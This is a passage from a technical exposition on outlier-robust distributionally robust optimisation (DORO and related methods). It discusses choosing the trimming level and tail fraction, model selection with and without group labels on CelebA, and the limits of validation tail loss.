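| 0.05 | 0.79 | 74% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 22% | 0% |
| 0.12 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |

The minority's loss is 1 in every row, yet the DORO risk falls from 1.8 to 0.2. At ε = 0.12, the minority's loss could rise to 100 and the risk would still be 0.2. A lower risk therefore doesn't show that a model is better when the models use different values of ε. For a fixed model, the DORO risk cannot rise with ε, because a larger ε only adds candidates for the clean part. A user who picked ε by the lowest risk would always choose the largest value tried. The tail fraction can't be chosen this way either, because a larger tail includes lower losses.

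The theory of Zhai and colleagues applies whenever ε is at least as large as the true noise level, and its bounds rise more slowly than ε. At k = 2, doubling ε raises the CVaR bound by about 68%. But the bounds only limit the total damage and don't show how it is divided between groups, so they don't establish that a high guess is safe. In the table, when ε rises from 0.02 to 0.05, no more outliers are removed and the minority loses a quarter of its weight.

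### The best settings on CelebA

As ε rose, average accuracy fell slightly, while worst-group accuracy peaked at ε = 0.005. Zhai and colleagues based their estimate of 0.5% noise on this peak. But the best ε is weak evidence of how many errors the data contain. On COMPAS, the best ε was 0.2, and a fifth of the records are unlikely to be wrong. More plausibly, ignoring unpredictable outcomes made training more stable, as in the earlier example of identical defendants.

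The gain from trimming on CelebA also seems too large for outliers alone to explain. With α = 0.2 and no trimming, CVaR's worst-group accuracy was 49.9%, lower than ERM's 53.9%. Trimming 0.5% raised it to 72.2%. But if 0.5% of the images are outliers, they can hold at most 2.5% of CVaR's weight at this α. Perhaps trimming also keeps the network from memorising its hardest images, since the two with the highest losses in each batch of 400 contribute no gradient. CVaR's weights would then affect training for longer. Comparing how closely the networks trained with and without trimming fit their training images would test this.

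When Zhai and colleagues varied α instead, with ε = 0.01, both versions of DORO did best at α = 0.25. The smallest group, blond men, makes up only 0.85% of the training images, so the usual rule would set α about thirty times lower. Several things could favour the larger value:

- With α = 0.0085, the tail of a batch contains only three or four images, so the gradient changes a great deal from batch to batch. With α = 0.25 it contains 99.
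- Before trimming, the larger α cuts the outliers' possible share of the weight from almost 60% to 2%.
- The hardest images come from many groups. ERM misclassifies about 5% of test images, and blond men account for only about 8% of these mistakes. A tiny tail might include few of them, whereas a tail of 25% can include every mistake and give each one four times its original weight.

However, a large tail weakens the formal guarantee. The average loss of a group with a share g of the data is at most α/g times the CVaR, and α/g is 29 here. A large tail is also not guaranteed to reduce the effect of outliers on the group. The contamination term in the CVaR bound shrinks in proportion to 1/α, but the factor α/g cancels this gain. The advantage of a large α on CelebA must therefore come from how the network trains and where its errors lie, and it may not carry over to other datasets.

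### Choosing settings with group labels

The simplest case is when the validation set has group labels. The user can then train with several values of α and ε, save the model at regular intervals, and keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on that set. Zhai and colleagues did this for their main comparison, saving 30 versions per run on CelebA.

Small groups make this choice noisy. If the smallest group has 50 validation examples and a model classifies 70% of them correctly, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points. Among 30 equally good models with independent errors, the highest-scoring one would seem about 13 points better than it is. Saved versions of one network make many of the same mistakes, so the bias is smaller, but the user still needs separate test data to measure the final accuracy.

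### Choosing a stopping point without group labels

Zhai and colleagues also tried three stopping rules that do not need group labels. The rules pick the saved model with the highest average accuracy, the lowest CVaR or the lowest DORO risk on validation data. All the worst-case methods used α = 0.2, and both versions of DORO used ε = 0.005. The table gives worst-group accuracy on CelebA in per cent.

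| Training method | Chosen with group labels | Highest average accuracy | Lowest CVaR | Lowest DORO risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 44.5 |
| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 | 38.8 |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| χ² | 63.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| χ²-DORO | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 23.6 |

CVaR-DORO beats ERM by 18 points with group labels, but without them it does no better than ERM under any of the three rules, and both χ² methods do much worse. CVaR-DORO had an advantage even in the comparison without labels, because it kept the α and ε that had worked best with them.

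Zhai and colleagues conclude that the field needs better selection rules, not that ERM is the better training method. The first column supports their conclusion, because training did produce versions of the model with high worst-group accuracy. But these versions only help a user who can identify them.

CVaR is a poor guide for choosing between models because it is only an upper limit on the worst group's loss. Suppose a validation set has ten examples, two of them from a small group, and α = 0.2. Model A has a loss of 1 on both examples from the small group and 0.1 on the other eight. Model B has a loss of 0.5 on both examples from the small group, 1.5 on two of the others and 0.1 on the remaining six. CVaR is 1 for A and 1.5 for B, so choosing the model with the lower CVaR means choosing A, although B's worst-group loss is half as large.

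Selecting models by accuracy on the worst share of the data does not help either, because Hu and colleagues showed that this ranks them in the same order as average accuracy. Zhai and colleagues infer that no rule can be provably better than choosing the highest average accuracy unless it uses some knowledge of the groups. Whatever model a rule selects, one can define a group made up of that model's mistakes, and no other model can do worse on that group. Real groups are not defined this way, so a rule could still work well in practice, but it would need assumptions about what they look like.

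Zhai and colleagues report that two further rules from 2021, Minmax and Greedy-Minmax by Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, also performed much worse than selection with group labels. Zhai's 2025 dissertation still describes the problem as open.

A flexible network trained for long enough may make almost the same predictions whatever the example weights, so longer training is not a safe default. For very wide networks trained with squared error, Zhai proves that regularisation prevents this only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. If the regularised model's average training loss ends below a small value s, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most the order of √s. For the weights to have a substantial effect, the user therefore has to regularise strongly, stop early or change the loss.

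Zhai illustrates the last option with linear classifiers trained on six images of handwritten digits. With the usual logistic loss, the parameters of the weighted and unweighted models, scaled to length one, were only about 0.06 apart when training stopped. With a loss that falls more slowly as predictions become more confident, the distance was above 0.22 and still growing.

### Validation tail loss

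In their survival study, Kim and colleagues chose settings by the average of the highest 10% of validation losses. Repeating the comparison with the highest 5% made little difference. For neural networks on the METABRIC breast cancer data, the worst group's C-index under their coupled method was 0.585 with the 10% rule and 0.570 with the 5% rule.

Their results also show that a low tail loss does not guarantee good predictions for the worst group. The table compares three methods on the same data, with 5% artificial outliers in training and the 10% rule. Tail loss is the average loss over the 5% of test patients with the highest loss.

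| Method | Test tail loss | Worst-group C-index |
|---|---|---|
| χ² DRO | 5.84 | 0.533 |
| Coupled method | 5.90 | 0.585 |
| Robust-Cox | 6.30 | 0.545 |

χ² DRO has the lowest tail loss and also the lowest worst-group score. This is indirect evidence about selection, because it compares different methods and not settings of the same one, and the C-index ignores calibration.

Kim and colleagues added no outliers to their validation data, but outliers there can change which model the rule picks. Suppose 1,000 validation examples have the same make-up as the training set above. Model A has a loss of 0.2 on the majority, 0.5 on the minority and 6 on the outliers. Model B is less confident, with losses of 0.4, 1 and 3. On clean validation data, the worst 10% have an average loss of 0.5 under A and 1 under B, so the rule correctly picks A. With the outliers included, the averages are 1.6 and 1.4,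 so the rule picks B. The loss from a wrong label is largest when the prediction is confident, so the rule can favour a model only because it is less confident.

Dropping the highest 2% of validation losses before selecting a model would restore the right choice, but this again requires the user to know ε. On CelebA, selecting by DORO risk was not consistently better than selecting by plain CVaR.

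### What the user has to know

The earlier search for σ, the limit on spread, partly checks the settings of the outlier-robust Wasserstein method, because it can rule out values that are too low for the data. DORO has no such check on ε, because it can trim any share of any dataset.

The check does not cover the radius, which Nietert and colleagues prove the user has to know. Their proof uses the loss z/θ + θ, where z is a measurement and θ > 0 is the decision. Every recorded z is 0, so a small θ such as 0.1 seems best. If the true value is 10, the loss at θ = 0.1 is about 100, whereas a user who had allowed for an error of 10 would have chosen θ = 3.2 and had a loss of 6.3. For any θ that a rule picks from the recorded zeros, a large enough error makes the loss arbitrarily worse than that of the best decision.

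Upper bounds on ε, σ and the radius are enough for a guarantee, but the guarantee then depends on these bounds rather than the true values. The outlier term is of order √(dε), so overstating ε by a factor of four doubles that term.

For both DORO and the Wasserstein method, auditing a random sample of records can give a rough estimate of ε. If auditors check 500 records and find five errors, the estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. That may be precise enough to protect a group that makes up 10% of the data. But a group that makes up 2% is smaller than the upper end of the interval, so trimming that much could remove the whole group.
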